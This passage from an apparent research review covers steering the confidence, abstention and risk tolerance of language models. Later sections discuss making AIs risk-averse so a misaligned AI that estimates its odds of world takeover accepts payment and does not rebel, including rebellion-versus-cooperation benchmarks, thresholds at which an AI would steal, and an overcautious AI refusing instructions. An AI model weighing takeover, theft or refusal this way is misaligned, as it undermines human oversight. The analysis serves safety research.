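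The difference between a curved and a straight path matters much less at small doses. Adding a perpendicular vector 6% as long as the activation turns the activation by 3.4° and lengthens it by only 0.2%. At larger doses, a dose-response curve plotted against the steering coefficient α mixes the effects of angle and length, so reporting both angle and length would make experiments easier to compare.

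### Confidence, risk and the cost of a curve

Weekdays and ages have a known order, and the model's answer names the value directly. Confidence and risk tolerance are harder to measure because a model's writing and choices reveal their level only indirectly. Wurgaft and colleagues studied only the next token, and they list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts that still need testing.

The weekday experiments by Gupta and colleagues include one direct result on uncertainty, from sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activations moved inwards, towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it from one day to the other. At an even split, their distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain. In this case, uncertainty varied along a nearly straight line.

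Steering another quantity in a straight line can accidentally change confidence. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a model whose predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300. Steering in a straight line moved the mean to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out, while following the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to its original value. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) also links curvature to uncertainty, but it concerns the path activations take from one token to the next, not a scale from unsure to sure.

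There is even less evidence on risk tolerance. Xu, Xu and Wu included questions based on a risk-taking scale when they measured how similarly two characters behave, but they pooled the answers with those for five other aspects of behaviour. Their results therefore cannot show whether cautious, moderate and reckless characters lie along a curve.

Fitting a curve also takes more data than computing a difference of means, which Kumaran and colleagues did with 50 examples. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each target, and their method adds computation for every token the model writes. The personality study combined each of its 2,000 characters with 40 questions. For each model, processing this data took about 45 minutes and mapping it took another 15. Oozeer and colleagues needed about 1,000 activations per task, but computing each path took about 30 seconds with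 an encoder that approximates distances, or three minutes with exact distances.

An easier first step would be to average the activations at each of three levels of confidence or risk tolerance. If the middle average lies close to the line between the other two, steering with a fixed vector already passes near it, and fitting a curve would gain little.

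## Can a model's confidence be turned up or down?

Steering changes a model's confidence fairly reliably, even with vectors made from a few dozen examples. It is harder to tell what has changed, because researchers use "confidence" for three different measurements, and steering can change one without changing the others.

Calibrated confidence is the probability a model gives its answer, rescaled to match how often such answers are right. Raw probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. They choose the temperature using a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues needed a temperature of 4.1. If one of four options has a logit 8 higher than each of the others, its raw probability is 99.9%, and dividing the logits by 4.1 lowers it to 70%.

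Verbal confidence is the level of certainty a model states when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the four models they tested, the correlation between verbal and calibrated confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Abstention (declining to answer) is a behaviour rather than an estimate. It is often what people want to adjust, and its response to steering has been measured best.

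### From confidence to abstention

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, whose steering vector the first section described, used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It had four phases:

1. The model answered every question and could not abstain. This gave a baseline for both calibrated and verbal confidence.
2. The model answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.
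3. The model answered 500 of the questions again while the researchers steered it.
4. The researchers told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B because steering requires access to a model's activations. In the other phases, they focused on GPT-4o and repeated the tests on Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen.

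When GPT-4o could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would skip, with an effect about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search found relevant text. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Around that point, 10 more points of confidence made abstaining about 12 percentage points less likely.

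The researchers then used steering to test whether changing confidence would change abstention, since a correlation alone can't show this. They added or subtracted the confidence vector at one layer at a time, in doses of 0.5 to 2 units, where one unit is 3% of the activation norm. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0% as the dose increased (correlation −0.99).

The change in abstention rate with steering strength looks almost linear, but it is steeper towards low confidence. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering two units towards low confidence raised this rate by 38 percentage points, while steering two units towards high confidence lowered it by only 21. In log-odds, the two changes are nearly equal, at 1.62 and 1.65, as expected from the S-curve.

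This regularity makes intermediate levels reachable, at least on average. Each unit changes the log-odds of abstention by about 0.82, so raising abstention from 28% to 40% should take about 0.65 units towards low confidence. This estimate would still need checking on new questions.

### Did steering change confidence or the decision rule?

Steering could reduce abstention either by raising the model's confidence in its answers or by making the model more willing to answer at the same level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated how much each contributed with a mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

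They measured confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. For the decision rule, they fitted curves relating confidence to abstention with and without steering, then compared the curves at the same confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to the decision rule.

The direct effect, which neither measure explains, was −0.32 in log-odds per unit of dose, compared with a total effect of −0.82. That is about 39% of the total, rather than the 7% left after subtracting the two measures' shares. The percentages are only a rough guide because effects on log-odds don't add up exactly in this kind of analysis.

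The 67% is also less informative than it seems. Gemma always gave its most likely option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The measure of confidence was the change in the gap between these two probabilities, so it was almost bound to explain much of the change in abstention. The analysis shows that steering moved probability from abstaining to the answers, but not that it changed a separate estimate of whether the answers were right.

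The threshold instructions acted directly on the decision rule. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not at the thresholds the instructions specified. At a confidence of 80%, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, yet it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. At that threshold, 13 of the rewordings led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions.

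### What happened to the errors

Steering made Gemma answer many more questions. This greatly increased the number of wrong answers, even though its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only slightly. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two.

| | Strongest steering towards low confidence | Strongest steering towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 33.5% | 93.0% |
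| Accuracy among answers | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

Moving from one end of the range to the other raised correct answers by 30 points and wrong answers by 29, so only about half of the extra answers were correct.

Whether adjusting the model's confidence is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero. Per 100 questions, the model scores about 6 points at the low-confidence end and 7 at the high-confidence end, so the setting hardly matters. If a wrong answer loses two points instead, the scores fall to about −7.5 and −36, and the model would do better to abstain on every question.

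Steering a model's confidence therefore doesn't necessarily calibrate it. A calibrated model is more confident when it is more likely to be right, but this steering shifted confidence on every question in the same direction by the same amount. When Kumaran and colleagues compared a randomly chosen right answer from Gemma with a randomly chosen wrong one, the right answer had the higher calibrated confidence only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Shifting all these values together can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

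### Confidence or readiness to commit?

As the first section noted, the steering vector mixes confidence with a tendency not to abstain. The researchers also recorded the activations while the model had the option to abstain, so adding the vector could have directly changed how likely the model was to abstain without changing its confidence.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes vectors that avoid this problem. Gemma 4 31B answered questions and rated its confidence with no mention of abstaining. It decided only later whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran made one vector from the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and a second vector the same way from calibrated confidence.

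The two vectors overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Kumaran removed the overlap by subtracting from each vector its component along the other. For example, if the verbal vector were (1, 0) and the calibrated one (0.4, 0.9), the calibrated one would become (0, 0.9).

Steering along either remaining direction changed how often the model abstained. Steering verbal confidence down made it abstain more often, and steering it up had a smaller, opposite effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained anyway. Confidence vectors can change abstention even when the examples used to build them contain no option to abstain.

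This only partly answers the objection. Kumaran tested a single steering strength, 12% of the activation norm, on 200 questions, so the result doesn't show how the effect varies with strength. The result also comes from a different model than the earlier experiment, which used Gemma 3. In Gemma 3, the two vectors had a similarity of about 0.80, and Kumaran considered them too closely aligned to separate.

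A vector can also encode a model's readiness to commit to an answer before anyone mentions abstaining. Kumaran tested how well each kind of confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model later stood by it. The score is AUROC, the same kind of pairwise comparison as the 62% above, which would be written as 0.62. Across eight models, verbal confidence predicted whether the model stood by its answer better than whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For calibrated confidence, the two scores did not reliably differ.

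This gap could arise even if verbal confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because verbal confidence will predict abstention very well if a model abstains whenever it falls below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed from verbal confidence everything that calibrated confidence could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance. Calibrated confidence is an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer, but if verbal confidence contained much further evidence, the remainder should have predicted correctness too.

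The activations showed the same pattern. Immediately after Gemma 4 answered, a probe predicted whether it would later commit or abstain with a score of 0.94, while the best score for predicting correctness was about 0.66. The two probe directions were almost exactly perpendicular. The answers formed two clusters along the decision direction, with few in between. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

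Two clusters would make graded control harder, because an intermediate steering strength would move activations into a range that the model seldom uses. However, the gap between the clusters may be smaller than it looks, since a probe trained to separate two groups tends to exaggerate the difference between them. The smooth average response in Gemma 3 doesn't establish that confidence changes gradually either, because the average could hide sudden switches on individual questions.

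### Where the model forms its stated confidence

The effect of a confidence vector also depends on which token researchers add it to. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt that contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon.

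The researchers tested whether the model forms its rating at the last colon or has already formed it by the end of the answer. They made vectors from 25 correct answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers rated "No chance", and added them at different positions. The main strengths were 6% and 15% of the activation norm.

| Position of the steered token | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
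| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Clear, strongest at layers 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | None |
| Earlier "Confidence" colon, inside the instructions | None |
| Final "Confidence" colon | Clear, strongest at layers 30–35 |

The result at the line break is the most informative because something that determines the rating is already present there, before the rating is requested. The model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so at the line break it has no information that a request for a rating will follow.

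Other interventions support this. When the researchers replaced the line-break activation of a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Replacing it with one from another high-confidence answer had much less effect.

They also blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the rating up to 21% of the time. The model therefore seems to gather information from the answer at the line break and pass it to the final colon several layers later.

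Probes could read confidence at some positions where steering had no effect, including the token right after the line break. In earlier experiments, probes could also read birth years and magnitudes in some cases where steering could not control them.

The steering position may also determine which kind of confidence changes. In the abstention experiment, steering just before the answer had a large effect on whether Gemma answered. Here, steering at the corresponding position left the stated confidence unchanged. Steering there might therefore make a model answer more often without making it claim more certainty. The two experiments used different vectors and questions, so this would need a direct test.

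Confidence may be harder to control precisely in models that reason at length. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, swapping activations again showed that the token after the answer carries confidence. But replacing that token's activation with an average did not disrupt the rating, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information.

### How evenly stated confidence responds

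Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured stated confidence at seven steering strengths in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To make their vectors, they asked each question with 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, then compared high and low confidence ratings of the same question. This keeps the questions' difficulty and topic out of the vectors.

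The next table shows average stated confidence on trivia questions when the model is steered with vectors made only from mathematics questions. The doses are shares of the average activation norm, so they are far larger than those used in Gemma.

| Dose | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 6.0% | 10.8% | 52.7% |
| −0.50 | 7.2% | 18.5% | 54.9% |
| −0.25 | 15.6% | 26.1% | 57.9% |
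| 0 | 24.2% | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 30.4% | 54.6% | 60.6% |
| 0.50 | 57.5% | 75.3% | 61.8% |
| 0.75 | 76.5% | 85.0% | 64.3% |

Confidence rises with every step in all three models, so the direction carries over from mathematics to trivia. The increase is uneven in Llama, where one step adds 6 points and the next adds 27, so Miao and Ungar's description of such responses as approximately linear fits it only loosely. In Qwen, confidence changes by less than 12 points over the whole range, too little to take the model from unsure to certain.

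The absolute confidence levels depend on details of the set-up as well as on the dose. In another set of runs, Llama's unsteered confidence on the same trivia benchmark averaged 48.1% instead of 24.2%.

These were base models, which have had no training as assistants. When Miao and Ungar applied the vectors to the instruction-tuned versions, stated confidence changed much less evenly. For Llama's version, it was 87.8% without steering and 85.8% at a dose of −0.25, but dropped to 39.2% at −0.50. Moderate doubt, which is probably the most useful setting for an overconfident assistant, lies somewhere between those last two doses.

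### From moving confidence to calibrating it

Steering every answer by the same amount towards lower confidence can improve calibration if a model is too confident about nearly everything. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with 3 billion parameters each answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They identified the ten components in each model that contributed most to inflated ratings and steered those components' outputs towards lower confidence.

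They used two measures of error, both of which are better when lower. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Dose | Qwen2.5 3B, calibration error | Qwen2.5 3B, Brier score | Llama 3.2 3B, calibration error | Llama 3.2 3B, Brier score |
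|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.7 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Both models improved greatly, with the best results at a middle dose. But calibration error can fall without the ratings becoming more useful. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% has a calibration error of zero, yet its ratings don't help anyone tell which answers to trust. Its Brier score would be a poor 0.25.

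Llama shows signs of this problem. When the dose rose from 0.5 to 0.6, its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020 but its Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. Steering affected only the later rating, so the answers were the same at every dose. Most likely, the ratings at the higher dose were closer to the average accuracy but distinguished less well between right and wrong answers.

To improve on this, steering has to adjust confidence differently for different questions, which requires information about which answers are right. Miao and Ungar found such information in the activations. A probe could predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Steering along the stated-confidence direction therefore changes the rating without using the model's information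 about its accuracy.

Researchers used two runs to bring a model's stated confidence closer to its actual chance of being right. In the first, the model answered while a probe estimated that chance. In the second, they steered the model's stated confidence towards the estimate. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. They kept the runs separate because steering the confidence rating while the model was also solving the problem made its answers less accurate.

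Even without giving a rating, a model can show confidence in how it phrases an answer. "Maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a direction for such hedging in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its mean activations on the questions it answered with the most hedging and those it answered with the least, as judged by a larger model. Adding this vector increased hedging, and subtracting it reduced hedging. A vector from one set of questions also worked on two others.

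Ji and colleagues then used the vector to try to reduce confident errors. They estimated a model's real uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. If all the answers name the same city, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two cities, it is 0.69. They then steered the model to make its hedging match this uncertainty more closely. The table shows the results as shares of all questions, averaged over three sets of questions.

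| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| All wrong answers | 32.4% | 25.7% | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| Right answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Refusals to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average across all three models. In Llama, about two thirds of the reduction came from answers that turned into refusals, and the rest from wrong answers that now included a hedge.

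Llama and Mistral lost few right answers. Llama gave about three fewer wrong answers for each right one it lost, and Mistral gave about six fewer. When uniform steering made Gemma abstain more, Gemma lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Part of this difference comes from the type of question, since Gemma chose among four options and would get a quarter of its blind guesses right. Matching the steering to each question's uncertainty probably also accounts for some of it.

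## Can a model's tolerance for risk be set?

Steering can make a model accept more or fewer gambles. Setting a specific level of risk aversion is harder because a model's risk tolerance varies with the stakes and the kind of decision. A model that rejects every gamble can also appear to be evaluating each one.

Suppose someone can take $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff over many tries, is 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble because its expected value is higher, while a risk-averse person may prefer the sure $3,000. The usual explanation is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If the utility of a sum is its square root, for example, the sure $3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6, so the person prefers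 the sure $3,000.

This person would value the gamble as much as a sure $2,560, whose square root is also 50.6. Economists call the $2,560 the certainty equivalent. The further it falls below the expected value, the more risk-averse the person is.

A model might also choose the $3,000 just because "for sure" sounds responsible. Making the safe option much worse than the gamble can distinguish this habit from risk aversion. Given a choice between $5 for sure and a 75% chance of $600, a moderately risk-averse person takes the gamble, but a model that habitually chooses whatever sounds safe takes the $5.

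### Building a vector from choices between gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, made a steering vector from the model's own choices. They worked with Gemma 2 9B in four steps:

1. They mapped the model's preferences. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, with varying probabilities. The model chose between two gambles, and the researchers kept the winner and drew a random new rival for it. Over 3,000 such choices, the gambles that the model liked best survived the most rounds.
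2. They recorded the model's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was.
3. They fitted a lasso regression (a linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero) to predict a gamble's place on the map from the activations. The weights, scaled to a length of one, became the steering vector.
4. They added the vector at every token, at multipliers from −900 to +900, while the model made four new decisions. One was the choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Another was between $5 and a 5% chance of $100. The other two replaced these gains with losses.

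The multipliers look enormous, but Presa and de Oliveira needed similar ones in the same model.

Positive steering made the model choose the risky option more often, and negative steering made it choose the sure one more often. A second vector, from the difference between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "guarantee", had little effect on choices. A third vector, from asking the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble, also worked. Both successful vectors came from responses to gambles, while the word vector may mostly represent danger as a topic. The word lists also put "loss" with risk and "gain" with safety, which mixes risk with whether an outcome is good or bad.

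It is less clear that the successful vectors represent risk aversion. Anyone who likes money prefers a gamble with a higher chance of $100, so the map reflects the appeal of large payoffs as well as attitude to risk. Adding the vector might simply make gambles more attractive, including bad ones. We can't tell from the four test decisions whether this happens, because the two options in each have equal or nearly equal expected values.

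The best layer for steering choices was also late, at layer 39 of 42. A vector added there could partly push the model toward the letter "A" or "B" rather than toward a type of option. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order of the gambles when they mapped preferences, but they do not report doing so for the steering test.

The effect carried over to tasks without two lettered options. The model rated the risk of 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping, from 1 to 7, and the vector from the map shifted these ratings more than either alternative. The word vector did better here than it had with choices, and under negative steering it beat the vector from stated prices. The vector from the map affected moral judgement as well as the willingness to gamble. When the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam", positive steering led to milder phrases such as "a minor offense",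 and negative steering to more disapproval.

None of the vectors noticeably changed the choices of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model already chose the risky option almost 100% of the time in all four decisions, and the S-curve is nearly flat at that level.

### Measuring the level a model already has

How often a model picks the safer option is an imperfect measure of its risk aversion. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that in standard models of noisy choice, a more risk-averse agent can choose the riskier option more often than a less risk-averse one. An extremely risk-averse agent may gain almost no utility from any dollar after the first few hundred. Two large prizes then have nearly the same utility, so the agent chooses between them almost at random.

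A better measure is the point at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units of a made-up currency) or a sure amount between 5 and 15. On average, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The GPT-5.6 result counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. Newer models probably calculate the expected value and follow it. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

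Most of the newest models always gamble when the sure amount is below a certain threshold and always refuse to gamble when it is above. To make such a model moderately risk-averse, a steering vector would have to move that threshold, rather than make the model choose the safe option half the time. A smooth rise in the average safe-choice rate could hide these abrupt switches.

The switching point also depends on who receives the payoff. Kimi K3 switched 1.82 tokens earlier when choosing for a person than for itself, and Claude Opus 5 switched 1.10 tokens earlier. GPT-5.6 switched at the same point for both. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios, including one about its own autonomy, while most other models stayed close to risk-neutral in all of them.

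Training can change a model's risk tolerance without anyone intending it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. They warn that this caution can keep models from taking worthwhile risks, so a developer might want to reduce risk aversion as well as increase it.

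### Why make an AI risk-averse?

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want to make AIs more risk-averse, at least about their own resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they consider an AI that has goals its developers did not intend and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If the AI is risk-neutral, it would cooperate only if offered more than half of everything. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate in return for a small payment.

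They recommend this utility function, where x is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−rx)

The constant r sets the degree of risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI makes the same choices between gambles however rich it already is. Utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more than a moderate sum. With r = 0.01, a 50% chance of the universe has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the AI believes that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars with a probability of 51%. It cooperates if

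0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Spread over time, this comes to around 10 cents a day.

Too much risk aversion creates a different danger, because an AI might then prefer stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success to waiting for a larger payment with a 51% chance of arriving. The table shows the formula's results for four values of r.

| r | Sure sum worth as much as a 50% chance of $100 | Payment needed to prevent rebellion | Steals the $10 instead? |
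|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | $50.00 | $3.9 million | No |
| 0.0001 | $49.88 | $39,000 | No |
| 0.01 | $38 | $393 | No |
| 0.1 | $7 | $39 | Yes, whatever the payment |

The acceptable range of risk aversion is wide, but it extends much further below the intended level than above it. An AI with one ten-thousandth of the intended risk aversion is still affordable, since the work of a very capable AI could be worth far more than its wages. But in this example, an AI with risk aversion r above about 0.07, only seven times the intended level, would steal. Someone setting the level by steering is therefore more likely to set it too high than too low.

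Payment works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to get paid than to succeed in a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI may be too sure of success for payment to work. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, paying them to reveal their real goals or help with safety research.

### Usefulness, caution and other objections

An AI arguably needs to be risk-averse only about its own resources. If it were also cautious with its users' resources, it might be less useful, since many worthwhile projects are gambles. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Developers could pay an AI in a similar way. This depends on the AI treating its own resources differently from other people's, which current training does not ensure. When researchers trained models to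 be risk-averse about their own money, the models also became somewhat more cautious with a user's money.

Excessive caution is a harder problem. A risk-averse AI cares a great deal about the worst outcomes, so it might refuse any instruction that made a catastrophe slightly more likely. If it cared only about human welfare, it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment would let the AI soften a catastrophe, for example by spending the money on people's welfare beforehand. Let q be the probability that the AI could still receive and spend its payment if a catastrophe occurred. The AI then obeys as long as the instruction multiplies the risk of catastrophe by less than

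1 / (1 − q)

This is 2 if q is 50%, 10 if q is 90%, and 1,000 only if q reaches 99.9%. If the initial risk is tiny, an ordinary instruction could multiply it by more than that. They admit that the problem isn't fully solved. They advise against giving a risk-averse AI the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and prefer an AI that follows instructions within limits.

Someone other than the developer might also bribe an AI that works for small payments. However, the AI gives more weight to the probability of being paid than to the amount. It would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developer over a 50% chance of the universe from a stranger, so the developer has the advantage as long as its promises are more credible.

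Another worry is that making a model risk-averse might also make it timid, unambitious or prone to regret, because the cautious characters in its training text may have those traits. Thornley and MacAskill suggest testing for these traits and adding examples of admirable risk-averse characters to the training data.

### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so the proposal works only if caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test this. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. A safe option called Cooperate represented accepting payment, and a riskier option represented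 rebellion.

Without training, Qwen3 8B chose to cooperate in about 2% of the astronomical gambles. The rate rose to 39% with activation steering, 52% with direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and about 70% with fine-tuning on worked answers. Steering shifted the log-odds of cooperating by 3.4 and fine-tuning by 4.7, so the steering vector transferred to these gambles better than it appears from the percentages. But even the fine-tuned model failed to cooperate about 30% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues consider too often for a reliable safeguard.

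How the methods rank may depend on the target. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that preference optimisation beat fine-tuning, especially for more complex utility functions. It also reports that instructions and examples in the prompt largely failed to keep the model at the target level on new questions.

A high rate of safe choices at high stakes does not show that a model has learned the intended degree of risk aversion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions. An AI with $70,000 can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. The gamble with the smaller prize is the better choice at the target level of risk aversion, r = 0.01, and also at a level 100 times lower, because the possible loss is so large. A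 model could therefore pass by always choosing the option less likely to lose everything, without having any particular r.

It is also unclear what "the same level" of risk tolerance means when the stakes change. Suppose an AI with r = 0.01 faces an even gamble between $5 and $15. It values the gamble at 1% less than its expected value of $10. If the sums are a million times larger, it values the gamble at 50% less, although r hasn't changed. When Mikaelson and colleagues gave models gambles of this form, Claude Opus 5 valued the small gamble at about 5% less than its expected value and the large one at about 15% less. This discount grew with the stakes, but far less than it would if r were constant. Anyone who chooses a steering strength using small gambles therefore has to decide whether r or the percentage discount should stay constant, and then test the vector at larger stakes.

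### Describing a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to give models a general disposition instead of training them on gambles. They wrote short descriptions, which they call constitutions, of a risk-averse character and specified r = 0.01 in each. The character also had to accept good bets, so that the models would not just learn to prefer certainty.

In training, the model answered open-ended questions about subjects such as personal finance and charity. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculated the probability of each word in those answers. Training then brought the model's probabilities closer to the copy's, so that the model behaved as though the constitution were always in its prompt. None of the training questions offered a choice between two options with stated probabilities, which is the benchmark's format.

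The method worked about as well on the benchmark's money gambles as training on the benchmark did. Its advantage was clearest when the researchers changed the format, for example by having the model act through a tool or by replacing percentages with words such as "likely". With the best constitution, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark. For the two Gemma models, training on the benchmark worked at least as well. When a question had no fixed options, models trained on the benchmark often reverted to their usual answer format and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

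Risk aversion grew unevenly with more training. The Gemma models changed little over about the first two million tokens, then quickly became much more risk-averse. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off.

At least one model also had the wrong degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues included gambles that an agent with r = 0.01 should only just accept. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on all of them and answered without calculating. It had apparently learned to be cautious, but not by how much, even though the constitution gave the number. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards, while their scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

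Another approach is to train the model to take a target risk level as an input. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that does this and can interpolate to levels it was not trained on. Risk in that paper refers to the worst-scoring outputs, such as rare harmful answers, so the method does not yet set a model's tolerance for gambles over money.

### One risk variable or several?

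If a model had one internal variable for risk tolerance, a single vector should change its behaviour in every kind of gamble. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested this with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models played three games that lose money on average:

- a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time
- an investment game with a safe exit and three gambles, which have the same expected loss but different spreads of outcomes
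- a "mystery wheel" whose odds the model doesn't know

For each game, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish rounds that ended in bankruptcy from those in which the model chose to stop. In Gemma, the three probe directions were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of about 0.04 or less. A separate predictor of risky betting, based on sparse autoencoder features, also failed when they applied it to a different game.

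Perpendicular probes are only weak evidence for separate variables, because a probe can put most of its weight on noise, as one did with birth years. Gemma's slot-machine probe even separated the two outcomes on the mystery wheel with an AUROC of 0.92, though this could be because little money is left in games that end in bankruptcy. When Lee and colleagues removed information about the balance from the activations, the direction shared by the games did no better than random directions in Gemma, and only somewhat better in Llama.

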